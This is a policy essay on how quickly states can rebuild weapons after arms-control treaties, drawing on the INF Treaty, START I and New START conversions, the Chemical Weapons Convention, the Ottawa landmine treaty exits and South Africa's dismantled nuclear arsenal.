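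Russia's best-known new missile is the Oreshnik, which it first fired in November 2024 at a factory in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Lewis (2025), in *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*, writes that it has a range of about 3,500 kilometres and can carry up to six nuclear warheads. He and two colleagues used satellite images to identify a former airfield in Belarus as its likely base. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus as fears grow over new threat*, reports that by September 2026 Ukraine's intelligence chief was saying that units of the brigade equipped with it were in Belarus. The following month the Russian state agency RIA Novosti also described the missile as stationed there, in *В Белоруссии рассказали, что защищает "Орешник"* (2026).

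The Oreshnik shows that a state could do a lot of useful work towards an INF-range missile while the ban was in force. Lewis notes that the US government traces it to the RS-26, which Russia had classified as an intercontinental missile. During the US Senate's ratification debate in 1988, some senators feared something similar and asked whether the Soviet Union could develop a new missile like the SS-20, fly it once beyond 5,500 kilometres and so take it outside the treaty. Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, confirmed that one such flight would make it a strategic missile. The State Department later added that this might not hold if the long flight used a different configuration, such as fewer warheads. The RS-26 gave Russia a tested design on which to base an INF-range missile once the treaty had ended.

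Neither side appears to have rebuilt its force of these missiles to anything near its 1987 size. The United States destroyed 234 Pershing IIs. Its first Dark Eagle battery holds eight missiles when fully loaded, according to Judson (2025), in *US Army's first hypersonic battery to be fully equipped by December*. American officials said in 2018 that Russia had deployed "several battalions" of the 9M729, but did not say how many missiles. The comparison is rough because the weapons also differ. Dark Eagle carries no nuclear warhead, unlike the Pershing II, and an Oreshnik can carry twice as many warheads as an SS-20.

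### Destruction and the ban

Because the missiles were destroyed early, a government that wanted a force of this kind after May 1991 had to build one. This soon mattered, because the Soviet Union broke up seven months after it blew up its last SS-20s. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited sites subject to inspection under the treaty, but no SS-20s. If the treaty had only put the missiles into storage, someone would have had to settle who owned and guarded them.

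The continuing ban did more than the destruction to prevent new missiles in the years that followed. The clearest evidence is the Tomahawk. The United States cut up 443 ground-launched Tomahawks, but its navy kept the same basic missile in service throughout. For the next 28 years, the main obstacle to putting Tomahawks back on land was legal, and the first test came about two weeks after the ban ended. The ban also seems to have slowed Russia, which, according to the United States, had to split its tests in two to hide their purpose.

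After the treaty ended, the United States flew a test missile within weeks and deployed a launcher overseas in less than five years, but took more than seven to field a complete Dark Eagle battery. Replacing the Pershing II would take less time than that, because Dark Eagle is a more difficult weapon and much of its delay came from testing. A usable force would still take longer than the first test flight, which involved a single missile and followed research begun before the treaty ended. The record supports an estimate of several years at peacetime speed, though an emergency programme might have been quicker.

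### Did either side want the old missiles back?

A simpler explanation for the missiles' absence is that neither side needed them, because other weapons could do the same military tasks. Frank Carlucci, the US defence secretary in 1988, told the Senate that the Soviet Union could aim its long-range missiles at Europe instead, "with some disruption to their programming", and that the United States could do the same. Henry Kissinger, a former secretary of state, testified that other Soviet missiles and aircraft could take over the SS-20's role. The SS-4 and SS-5 were already old in 1987, and by 2019 any surviving missile would have been at least about thirty years old.

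The new American missiles also serve a different purpose. Woody (2026) reports in *US Army long-range fires make a splash on the frontline with China* that the Army has been upgrading its missiles and rocket artillery largely in response to China's arsenal. Pershing IIs, designed to carry nuclear warheads into the Soviet Union, would have been of little use for that.

This explanation works well for the old hardware but less well for the class of missile. In the 1980s both governments considered these weapons vital, and the Pershing II, the American cruise missile and the SS-23 were all recent designs with years of service ahead of them. From the mid-2000s Russia complained that the treaty denied it weapons that neighbours such as China were acquiring. According to the United States, Russia was already developing such a missile. Both countries later built new missiles of the same range, so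 demand for them persisted, even if it had changed.

For most of the treaty's life, then, the ban, the weak demand and the destruction all helped keep the missiles from returning, so their effects are hard to separate. A cleaner test would need a state that wanted its weapons back, faced no ban and still could not replace them quickly, but the INF Treaty does not provide such a case. When the ban ended, Russia had already deployed a replacement, if the American account is right, and the United States had a suitable missile on its ships.

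## Converting weapons instead of destroying them: START I and New START

The INF Treaty required both sides to destroy their missiles. The treaties on longer-range nuclear weapons also allowed conversion, which means altering an item so that it loses the capability the treaty limits but can stay in service for another use. For example, instead of scrapping a bomber, a country could convert it to drop only non-nuclear bombs.

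The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I in 1991, and the United States and Russia signed its eventual replacement, New START, in 2010. Both treaties limited intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers. They also limited launchers, which are the silos, vehicles and submarine tubes that hold and fire the missiles. New START expired on 5 February 2026, so observers can now see what happens to converted weapons when no treaty covers them.

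States like conversion because bombers and submarines are expensive and a country can rarely spare them. The US Navy has 14 Ohio-class ballistic-missile submarines, each built with 24 launch tubes. Removing 56 tubes by scrapping whole submarines would have meant giving up three. Instead, the Navy disabled four tubes on each submarine and kept all 14 in service. The tubes are still in the hulls, which is a drawback for a rival.

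### START I's cuts and depths

START I set out its procedures in the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, an American research group. For elimination, it prescribed the following:

| Item | What the owner had to do | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Missile for a mobile launcher | Remove, burn or blow up the fuel; crush, flatten, halve or blow up the motor casings, nozzles and front section | None stated |
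| Missile silo | Remove or destroy the door; dig out the silo to at least 8 metres or blast it to at least 6 | 180 days |
| Submarine launch tubes, first method | Remove the whole missile section of the submarine | 270 days |
| Submarine launch tubes, second method | Remove every tube and the hull around it; cut the tubes in half | 180 days |
| Heavy bomber | Cut off the tail away from any assembly joint; take off the wings; cut the fuselage in two where the wings attach | 60 days |

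Each side did much of its checking by satellite. A state that destroyed a silo had to leave the hole open for 90 days so that the other side could photograph it. It also had to leave the remains of a destroyed bomber in view for 90 days, unless the other side inspected them sooner.

The protocol required missiles to be destroyed only if they belonged to mobile launchers. For silos and submarines, it had procedures for the launcher but none for destroying the missile. This is probably because a missile is of little use without a launcher, and silos and submarines are hard to replace in secret, while the trucks used as mobile launchers are not.

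Some methods that START I counted as elimination left a usable vehicle or submarine. Workers cut down a launch truck much as under the INF Treaty. It could then do other work, but nobody could weld anything onto the chassis to lengthen it again. A submarine could return to service once it had a new hull section without missile tubes. Rearming it with ballistic missiles would have required a shipyard to cut the hull open and build another missile section.

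The protocol set conversion procedures only for bombers, and they were much less exact than those for scrapping them. It specified where to saw through a bomber being scrapped, but only the required result for one being converted. The owner had to modify the weapons bays so that they could not carry nuclear weapons, and remove or modify the external fittings for such weapons. The owner then parked the bomber at a viewing site, where the other side had 20 days to inspect it.

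### New START's looser rules

New START allowed each country 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the treaty counted non-deployed launchers to stop either country from keeping a large reserve of empty launchers that it could fill quickly. The United States had more launch tubes and bombers than these limits allowed, so it needed a way to remove some from the count.

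START I's elimination procedure for submarines required the owner to remove every missile tube. New START let a country convert individual tubes and keep the rest of the submarine's missiles. The owner could largely choose the method of conversion, provided the other side could confirm the result. New START's rules on destruction were also looser, allowing a country to fill a silo with earth or gravel instead of digging it out.

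### Thirty bombers and 56 launch tubes

Published counts of converted B-52H bombers, a type of American heavy bomber, differ partly because the plan changed. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported an early Air Force proposal to make "roughly 28" of them conventional-only. *After New START* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2026) reports that the Air Force had converted 41 by March 2017. It kept 30 of those in the active fleet, put ten into long-term storage and lost one in an accident.

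The most important figure is therefore the 30 B-52s, out of an active fleet of 76, that could no longer carry nuclear weapons; the other 46 still could. The total of 76 predates a deadly crash that interrupted tests of the B-52's new radar in 2026, as Novelly (2026) reports in *Air Force will resume B-52 radar testing with second bomber*.

The physical changes to the B-52s were small, according to a 2018 Russian letter quoted in TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. Technicians removed the switch that enables nuclear weapons by code, along with its connection box, and fixed a plate where the switch had been. They also removed some cable connectors and capped the ends of the wires. Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, thought the wiring was probably still in place. From outside, a nuclear-capable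 B-52 differs from a converted one by a pair of antennas on the rear fuselage.

The Navy sealed four of the 24 tubes on each Ohio-class submarine and removed some of the tubes' internal components, according to TWZ's *What The Sunset Of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, said in March 2026 that the fleet had 14 of these submarines with 20 tubes each, or 280 in all (Defense One's *More Columbia-class submarines?* (2026)), so the Navy disabled 56 tubes. The TWZ article gives the number of submarines as ten rather than the official 14.

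### Russia's complaint

New START's limits took effect on 5 February 2018, and Russia formally complained about the American conversions the same day. It said it "cannot confirm that these strategic arms have been rendered incapable" of nuclear use. Russian officials thought the United States could easily undo the changes. They also argued that inspectors could watch the Air Force follow its procedure but could not tell by looking whether the aircraft had permanently lost the capability. Scappatura and Tanter think this objection referred to the electronics in the weapons bay, which the treaty gave inspectors no means of testing.

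The United States maintained that its conversions complied with the treaty. New START required a converted item to be incapable of nuclear use, and an aircraft without its enabling switch met that standard even if a technician could put the switch back. It is unclear whether the Air Force later did anything more to the bombers to meet Russia's concerns.

Russia was right that the changes were easy to reverse. Brian Knight, an official in the Air Force's B-52 programme office, later called restoring the bombers "relatively easy". Gunzinger described the partial conversion of the fleet as a hedge against an uncertain future, which worked only because the Air Force could reverse it. But this does not show that the United States broke the treaty, because the text Russia had signed defined conversion by what an item could do at the time of inspection, regardless of how long it would take to restore.

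Checking became even harder when inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and did not resume. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, though both countries said they would keep to the numerical limits. For the last years of New START, Russia had to rely on satellites and other intelligence to judge whether the converted bombers and tubes had changed since it last saw them.

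### What has happened since the treaty expired

New START ended because its term ran out. Neither country withdrew, so neither had to give notice or name any extraordinary events. The physical result was the same as if the United States had withdrawn. On 6 February 2026 it was free to restore every converted bomber and launch tube, but all of them were still missing the parts removed in conversion.

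Expiry did give more warning. New START allowed only one extension, of five years, and the two presidents used it in 2021, so both governments then knew exactly when the limits would lapse. They could prepare for that date, as the US Congress did more than a year ahead.

A law that President Joe Biden signed on 23 December 2024 permits the Air Force to make its converted B-52s nuclear-capable again once New START is no longer in force. Scappatura and Tanter explain that the provision, section 1626, does not require this. If the administration goes ahead, the Air Force must start preparing the aircraft for nuclear certification within 30 days of the treaty's expiry and finish by the end of 2029. The law does not specify whether it covers the ten bombers in storage.

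Officials have repeatedly said that they are ready and that the decision belongs to the president. General Thomas Bussiere, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, which operates the bombers, said so in June 2025 (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Ready to Deploy More Nukes Once Arms Control Treaty Ends*). Shortly after the treaty expired, the command told TWZ that it could convert the entire B-52 fleet "if directed by the President". In a speech on 6 February, Thomas DiNanno, the senior State Department official for arms control, used nearly the same words about America's non-deployed nuclear capacity, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026).

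The 30 days ended on 7 March 2026, and by early December the government had not publicly announced a decision to restore the bombers. Testimony to Congress in April suggested that restoring them was not a priority. In *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*, Gebara (2026), the general responsible for the Air Force's nuclear policy, said that any increase in capacity must not compete with the existing programme to replace old weapons.

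A budget law of July 2025 provided $62 million for converting the submarine tubes back, to be spent after 1 March 2026, but no decision to do so is publicly known. In February, TRT World's *US considers expanding nuclear arsenal, resuming underground testing* (2026), which summarised a New York Times report, described reactivating the tubes as one possible step. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported that the Navy had already begun putting more missiles on some submarines.

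Later evidence, however, suggests that the Navy had not reopened any tubes. Correll still counted 20 per submarine in March, and Howard (2026) gave the same number in October in *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries*. Howard, a serving naval officer, was arguing that the fleet has too few tubes, so she would have had good reason to mention any that had been reopened.

### Why easy steps remain untaken

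Ten months after the treaty expired, the United States had apparently restored neither the bombers nor the tubes, although the work is cheap and Congress had allowed it. One reason may be Russia's likely response. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said on 11 February that Russia would keep observing New START's central limits only as long as the United States did.

The United States has very little room under the limit of 800. It has 400 silos with missiles, 50 empty silos in working order, 280 submarine tubes and 46 nuclear-capable B-52s, which makes 776 before counting its B-2 stealth bombers. Restoring the 30 B-52s would raise the total to 806, and reopening the 56 tubes instead would raise it to 832. Either step alone would break the condition that Lavrov set.

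Russia could then add warheads to its own missiles. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia has room for about 400 more on its ICBMs and 200 to 300 more on its submarines. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, warned the Senate that Russia might add warheads faster than the United States. The political consequences of restoring the bombers could therefore be far more serious than the expense.

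The United States also has quicker ways to enlarge its force. Within days or weeks, it could load weapons stored at bomber bases onto the aircraft that can already carry them. Adding warheads to the missiles in each submarine's 20 working tubes would take many months but would realistically provide 400 to 500 more. Reopening all 56 disabled tubes would add only about 220 to 280 warheads if each extra missile carried the present average of four or five.

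The Air Force also has too few missiles to fill its nuclear-capable bombers. The B-52 may now carry only one nuclear weapon, an air-launched cruise missile, and each aircraft can hold 20 of them. The present 46 nuclear-capable bombers could therefore carry 920 missiles, but Scappatura and Tanter cite an estimate that only about 500 are available. Thirty more nuclear-capable aircraft would let the Air Force spread those missiles across more bombers, but would not increase the number of missiles. The replacement missile is due to enter service in 2030.

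### Restoring a converted item and replacing a destroyed one

The Air Force estimated in 2024 that restoring the bombers would cost $4.5 million (Albon, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*, 2024). For 30 aircraft, that is $150,000 each. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said the work would cost "a great deal of money" on top of the expense of keeping such old aircraft flying. The two claims may not conflict, since the estimate is so low that it probably covers little beyond the alterations, and crews also need training and each aircraft needs nuclear certification.

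No official has published how long restoration would take, but the original conversions give a rough guide. The Air Force converted 41 bombers in about a year and a half. At that pace, it could restore 30 in a little over a year, and the first few much sooner. The fleet's poor condition could slow this down. In *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces*, Davis (2026), the current head of Global Strike Command, told the Senate that only 53 per cent of B-52s were available, that parts were scarce and that the maintenance depots had too many aircraft. In an emergency, though, the Air Force could have the depots work on the 30 bombers first.

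If the Air Force had cut up those 30 bombers under START I's rules, it could not have restored them. It would have had to wait for the B-21, a new stealth bomber that is still in flight testing and should reach its first operational base in 2027. The Air Force is spending $4.5 billion in the 2026 financial year just to speed up B-21 production, a thousand times its estimate for the B-52 work. The United States at least has a new bomber almost ready, while a country without one would have to design it first.

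The tubes fall in between. The Federation of American Scientists expects that reopening them would take several months, if not years, and would meet significant opposition within the government. If the $62 million covers all 56, the cost is about $1.1 million per tube. The Navy would still need missiles and warheads to put in them. Under START I's procedure for submarines, it would instead have had to build new missile sections or new submarines.

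The United States has 50 silos that it emptied without damaging them, but the Federation of American Scientists thinks reloading them would probably take several years because money and staff are short. An intact launcher therefore does not guarantee a quick restoration. Still, if the United States had excavated those silos to a depth of eight metres, it would have had to build replacements before it could load any missiles.

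The B-52 conversion gave Russia little protection under the test introduced earlier, which subtracts the time before others notice from the restoration time. The first bombers could be ready within months, and without inspections Russia might not notice the work until new antennas appeared on the aircraft, if then. Russia was protected instead by its own ability to load more warheads quickly. That ability makes a surprise less dangerous for Russia, but it also means that both countries could expand their forces within months of a decision by either one.

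The Navy's shipbuilding plans will cut the number of tubes more lastingly than New START did. It is replacing the 14 Ohio-class submarines with at least 12 of the new Columbia class, which have 16 tubes each. Twelve would carry 192 tubes, compared with 280 working tubes now and 336 on the same 14 submarines before the New START conversions. No treaty requires this reduction, but as Howard points out, the shape of the hull fixes the number of tubes, and the new submarines should serve for about half a century. Correll has said that the country may need more than 12. Because the Columbia class will have no sealed tubes to reopen, a future government that wants more tubes will have to build another submarine.

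## Destroying stocks while the ability to produce remains: chemical weapons and landmines

The treaties on missiles and bombers dealt with finished weapons and left most of the factories standing. How much that matters depends on how quickly a factory can refill the stores. As a rough formula,

time to restore a stock = time to restart production + number of items ÷ rate of production.

A state that destroys its stock but keeps a working factory can restart production at once. If it has demolished the factory too, it must first build another. The time needed to replace the stock then depends on the item. A navy that scraps its submarines needs years to replace them even if the shipyard is intact, while a plant that makes 4,000 landmines each working day could replace a million in about a year. For an AI model, the weights are the stock and the computing power to train another is the production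 capacity.

Two agreements from the 1990s treat production capacity differently. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to destroy their chemical weapons and to destroy or convert the plants that made them. The Ottawa Treaty, the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, requires members to destroy their mines and stop making them, but lets them keep the factories. No state has left the Chemical Weapons Convention, while five left the Ottawa Treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, and at least three of those five plan to make mines again.

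### What counts as destroying a chemical weapon

The Convention's verification annex sets a physical standard for destruction in the part titled *Destruction of Chemical Weapons and Its Verification Pursuant to Article IV*, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) hosts online. A state must convert the chemicals "in an essentially irreversible way to a form unsuitable for production of chemical weapons" and make the shells, bombs and other devices permanently unusable.

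The word "essentially" is needed because chemists can reverse many reactions if they spend enough. The practical standard is whether the residue would help a state rearm, and it would not if starting again from fresh industrial chemicals were easier.

A state may choose how to destroy its chemical weapons, but it may not dump them in water, bury them or burn them in open pits. These methods were cheap and quick, and several armies dumped chemical shells at sea after the Second World War. The Convention instead requires specially designed facilities, which a state has to build and test before it can destroy much. This rule protects people and the environment, but it also delays destruction, so the state keeps a usable stock for longer.

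The annex limits what a state can do with its weapons before destroying them. The state may move them out of storage only to destroy them. It may maintain them under inspection but may not replace the agent or the munition bodies. If the state withdrew halfway through, its remaining weapons would therefore be older and perhaps less reliable than when it joined.

### Closing, demolishing and converting the plants

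*Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities And Its Verification*, another part of the same annex, available in FAS's copy, sets out the rules for production plants. A state must first close its plants, normally within 90 days of joining. Workers disconnect the production equipment and utilities, block pipes with metal plates called blind flanges, take safety systems out of service and cut road and rail access for heavy transport. These steps are disablement, since a maintenance crew could reconnect the equipment and remove the plates.

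The state must then destroy the plant's buildings and equipment, including standard items that any chemical factory might use. It has ten years to finish if the plant made chemicals on Schedule 1, the Convention's list of nerve agents, mustard gas and other substances with few peaceful uses. It has five years for other plants. The annex measures capacity in tonnes of agent. A state that destroys a Schedule 1 plant must also destroy any declared weapons plant that supplied it or filled its product into munitions. Without this rule, a state could keep its filling plant and would have to rebuild only part of the production chain.

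One rule sets a minimum restoration time. A state may temporarily convert a production plant to destroy weapons, but returning it to production must take at least as long as reactivating a closed plant under maintenance. New START set no such minimum for restoring converted bombers.

Permanent conversion to civilian use has stricter conditions. The state must explain why it wants to keep the plant and how it will prevent a "standby" weapons capability. It must destroy all specialised equipment and remove any features that distinguish the buildings from ordinary chemical works. The converted plant may not handle Schedule 1 chemicals or those on Schedule 2, which include important ingredients for weapons. For ten years, inspectors can enter at any time, see every area and take samples.

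Those ten years of access are a continuing obligation, so they would end early if the state left the Convention. The destroyed equipment would still be gone, but the state would have a usable chemical plant with power, water and trained staff, and could start by installing new equipment instead of building on a bare site. By the OPCW's count, members declared 97 production plants, destroyed 74 and converted 23.

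Even after complete demolition of its weapons plants, a country still has its wider chemical industry. Engineers, pumps and reactors that make pesticides or medicines could help rebuild a weapons plant. The annex therefore makes restarting production take longer, but a state would not have to start from nothing.

### The missed deadlines

According to the OPCW, eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons agent between them. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000, together more than nine-tenths of the total.

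The Convention took effect on 29 April 1997 and gave its members ten years to destroy their most dangerous weapons, in stages. They could ask for more time, but the annex allowed no extension past April 2012, 15 years after the Convention took effect. Russia and the United States both missed that deadline, but the other members had agreed in 2011 to let them continue under closer reporting. Russia finished in September 2017. On 7 July 2023, in Kentucky, the United States destroyed the last weapon in the world's last declared stockpile, a rocket filled with sarin.

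Destruction therefore took 26 years, compared with three for the INF missiles. Neither government appears to have delayed to keep a military option, since much of the time went to building safe facilities and winning local approval. The delay still posed the same risk to a rival as a deliberate one would have.

No former possessor is known to have rebuilt a stockpile on the old scale. But none has left the Convention either, so all of them have remained bound by the ban. The case shows that states can permanently destroy a very large stock, but it provides no direct evidence of how quickly one of them could replace it after leaving.

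It also gives little information about small quantities. Destroying a large stockpile does not prevent an assassination, which needs only a tiny fraction of a kilogram. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia had finished destroying its declared 40,000 tonnes, someone used a nerve agent of the Novichok group against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility and had never declared any agents of this type.

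### Syria

Syria carried out its main obligations far earlier than Russia or the United States. It joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack in Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people. Within three weeks of joining, it had disabled the critical equipment at its declared production and filling plants. By June 2014 it had destroyed or shipped out the last of roughly 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. Other countries finished destroying the exported chemicals by January 2016.

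On 4 April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, Syria. A joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW concluded that the Syrian government was responsible. OPCW investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for two sarin attacks in nearby Ltamenah in March 2017. The government denied using chemical weapons.

The joint investigation found that the sarin at Khan Shaykhun had most likely been made with a key ingredient from Syria's original stockpile, based mainly on impurities characteristic of the way Syria made that ingredient. The simplest explanation is that the government had kept some back, which would mean its declaration was incomplete. But impurities are more reliable evidence of how a chemical was made than of when, so Syrian chemists could instead have made a fresh batch by the old method, which would mean that Syria's capacity to produce the ingredient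 had survived.

The chlorine attacks, which began in 2014 while ships were still removing the declared chemicals, are easier to explain. Chlorine has so many ordinary uses, such as treating drinking water, that the Convention bans only its use as a weapon and does not require states to declare or destroy it. A government that wants to use it as a weapon can take it from civilian supplies, so the restoration time is close to zero and inspectors have no weapons plant to demolish.

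The OPCW had reason to doubt Syria's declaration long before 2017, because the government kept amending it as inspectors found discrepancies. Members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until April 2021, four years after the Khan Shaykhun attack. Inspectors gained access to undeclared sites only after the government fell in December 2024.

Removing the declared stock probably still limited what the government could do. It had lost the material for repeated attacks with hundreds of tonnes of agent, and none of the later attacks killed as many people as Ghouta. American air strikes in 2017 and 2018 may also have restrained it, and it may have had less need for chemical weapons because it was winning the war by other means. Syria remained a member throughout, so its record is evidence about incomplete destruction and cheating, and we need to look at the landmine treaty for evidence about withdrawal.

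### Five states leave the Ottawa Treaty

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on or disturbs it. A new member of the Ottawa Treaty has four years to destroy its stock. By 2025, 94 states had destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), a summary of the annual report by the campaign that promoted the ban. The treaty lets members keep some mines for training and research, and Finland kept more than 12,000.

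The treaty does not cover mines designed to destroy vehicles, so a member could keep making anti-tank mines, which require much the same explosives and many of the same skills as anti-personnel mines.

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and Finland's prime minister followed in April. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson 2026) reports that all five states gave formal notice between 27 June and 20 August, citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Russia has never been a member. Each exit took effect six months after notice.

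A state cannot complete its withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty while it is at war, so a government that expects to need mines has to leave before the fighting starts. Ukraine was already at war when it announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation, and the other members replied that the treaty does not allow this. Ukraine did, however, have better access to mines than its neighbours. It had missed its 2010 deadline for destroying its stock and still had some mines in 2025, and the United States had offered it more in late 2024.

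Finland had destroyed well over a million mines by 2015, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's website. Poland destroyed about a million. The Baltic states rebuilt their armies only after 1991 and had far fewer to destroy.

| State | Exit took effect | Known plans by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 December 2025 | Regards mines as a possible future option |
| Latvia | 27 December 2025 | New factory approved, for anti-tank mines |
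| Lithuania | 27 December 2025 | Hundreds of millions of euros for mines of both kinds; domestic production planned |
| Finland | 10 January 2026 | One million mines for about €100 million; production from 2028 |
| Poland | 20 February 2026 | Supply contracts for millions of mines under discussion |

Lithuania's figure comes from its deputy defence minister, whom Eunews quotes. He gave no separate amount for anti-personnel mines. Officials in Latvia and Poland said at the time that they could start production quickly if necessary. Latvia has since approved a factory, but the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Valdība apstiprina jaunas prettanku mīnu ražotnes izveidi Latvijā* (2026) describes it as an anti-tank mine plant that can also fill warheads. The plant would give Latvia much of the equipment and experience needed to make smaller mines if the government wanted them.

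Poland has the most demanding timetable for using mines. Around the time its exit took effect, Prime Minister Donald Tusk set the goal of being ready to lay mines along the border within two days of a threat, according to Counter-IED Report. That requires a ready stock near the border. Geekweek Interia's *Miny przeciwpiechotne wracają* reports that the army was still consulting possible suppliers in July 2026. One was Belma, a Bydgoszcz company that hopes to make millions of mines.

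By early December 2026, none of the five was publicly known to have received new anti-personnel mines, though armies do not always announce deliveries.

### Finland's order for a million mines

Finland has published the most detail. The army began preparing to buy mines as soon as the exit took effect. In January 2026 the government hoped the first mines would be ready in 2027, according to Ukrinform's *Finland plans to produce anti-personnel mines*. By October the target for starting production was 2028.

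The October plan is to buy a million mines from Finnish companies for about €100 million, according to Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026). That is roughly €100 each, including any cost of setting up production, since the government plans no separate subsidy. Finland spent 2.4 per cent of its GDP on defence in 2024, or about €6.5 billion, so the order would cost around 1.5 per cent of that year's defence spending.

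Colonel Riku Mikkonen, the army's inspector of engineers, believes about half a dozen Finnish companies could make the mines. Some already make explosive charges and shells, while others are ordinary machining firms. The army wants two types, a pressure mine that goes on or under the ground and a tripwire mine that soldiers can fix to a tree. Mikkonen says Finland had both types before it gave them up in 2012.

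Unlike the INF case, Finland's comes close to testing what happens when a state wants its old weapons back after a ban ends. Finland has not been bound by the treaty since January, and it wants the same kinds of mines as before, in about the same number. The mines it destroyed were mostly of a 1960s design, but Mikkonen says such mines can last more than 50 years in storage. If Finland had locked them away, it could probably have had a large number back in service within days or weeks of leaving. Instead, it expects to wait at least two years for the first new ones.

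Rebuilding the full stock will take longer. The army has not said how fast the factories would make mines. If they started in mid-2028 and made a million a year, Finland would have its full stock in mid-2029, about three and a half years after its exit.

### How much delay destruction buys

The mines are technically easier to produce than the two-year wait suggests. Nine months after leaving, Finland had signed no production contract and was still finding out which companies were interested. A Finnish defence ministry report had earlier described the mines as simple to produce and operate, according to Brussels Signal (2025). The slow part has been ordinary peacetime procurement, which a government could shorten greatly if it expected an attack. An emergency programme might well produce usable mines within months, though no published estimate exists.

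Finland also has a stopgap in the directional charges its army already uses, which throw metal fragments towards an approaching enemy. Militarnyi's *Finland to Begin Purchasing and Manufacturing Anti-Personnel Mines in 2026* notes that they can work as mines. The Ottawa Treaty allows such charges if a soldier sets them off, but not if the victim does, so adding a tripwire turns them into banned mines. Like the American navy's Tomahawks under the INF Treaty, the permitted charges preserved much of the forbidden capability, and Finland could start training to use them as mines as soon as the ban ended.

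Demolishing mine factories would not have added much. The Finnish military made most of the old mines itself, and today ordinary machine shops could make many of the parts. Destroying a chemical weapons plant delays renewed production because its specialised equipment and safety systems take time to replace. Simple mines need no comparable plant, so a country would have to destroy its whole metalworking and explosives industry to get a similar effect.

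Other states' decisions have done more to slow Finland down. Leaving the treaty ended Finland's own continuing obligations, but Demokraatti reports that few foreign suppliers are available because most of Finland's partners still belong to the treaty and cannot make mines. The United States, South Korea and Israel are outside it, but the choice is so narrow that domestic production is partly a necessity.

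For a cheap, simple weapon, then, early destruction seems to delay rearmament by two or three years if the departing state is in no great hurry, and perhaps by only months if it is. That loss is too small to deter a government that feels threatened from leaving. Even the delay depends partly on how many other states stay in the treaty. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) puts the remaining membership at 162, so most countries are still barred from trading in mines. But Mikkonen thinks Poland and the Baltic states may want to buy Finnish mines, and if Finland starts exporting them, the next state to leave could get its mines sooner.

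## Ending a nuclear programme: South Africa compared with Iran and North Korea

Landmines are quick to replace because ordinary factories can make them. A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which a country can produce only in specialised plants, and a first attempt usually takes many years. A state that dismantles its nuclear programme and then changes its mind should therefore face a much longer delay than Finland does with its mines. South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up, and it has not tried to get them back. Iran and North Korea removed, disabled or blew up parts of their programmes, but later reversed many of those steps.

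### South Africa's six devices

South Africa began secret research on nuclear explosives in 1971, at first for possible use in mining. In 1974 the prime minister turned the work into a small weapons programme. The main official account is the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), which inspectors compiled from South African records and interviews.

South Africa's engineers chose a gun-type design, the simplest kind of nuclear weapon, which fires one piece of highly enriched uranium (HEU) into another. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent of the isotope uranium-235. An enrichment plant has to raise that share to at least 20 per cent to make HEU, and usually to about 90 per cent for a weapon. By mid-1977 the engineers had a complete device except for its uranium core, but the country's pilot enrichment plant did not produce enough HEU for a core until about two years later,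 in the second half of 1979.

The first device, finished in November 1979, was suitable only for an underground demonstration. Over the next ten years the state arms company, ARMSCOR, built five more, which an aircraft could carry, and the core and some parts of a seventh. Each weapon contained an estimated 50 to 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and had an explosive force of 10 to 18 kilotons, according to NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types*.

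In November 1989 the government of South Africa's new president, F. W. de Klerk, decided to stop making nuclear weapons. On 26 February 1990 he ordered ARMSCOR in writing to dismantle them, melt down the highly enriched uranium and return it to the Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC), the state body that had produced it. The pilot enrichment plant closed the same month. Workers destroyed the parts that would reveal most about the design, detonating the explosive ones and cutting up and melting the rest.

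South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991. Its safeguards agreement, which gave IAEA inspectors the right to check all its nuclear material, took effect on 16 September. According to the IAEA's chronology, the last highly enriched uranium left ARMSCOR, the state arms company, only on 6 September, eight weeks after South Africa joined the treaty and ten days before the safeguards began. The usual account, which the IAEA's *Director General's Statement on the Occasion of the Presentation* repeats, is instead that the country dismantled its weapons before it joined.

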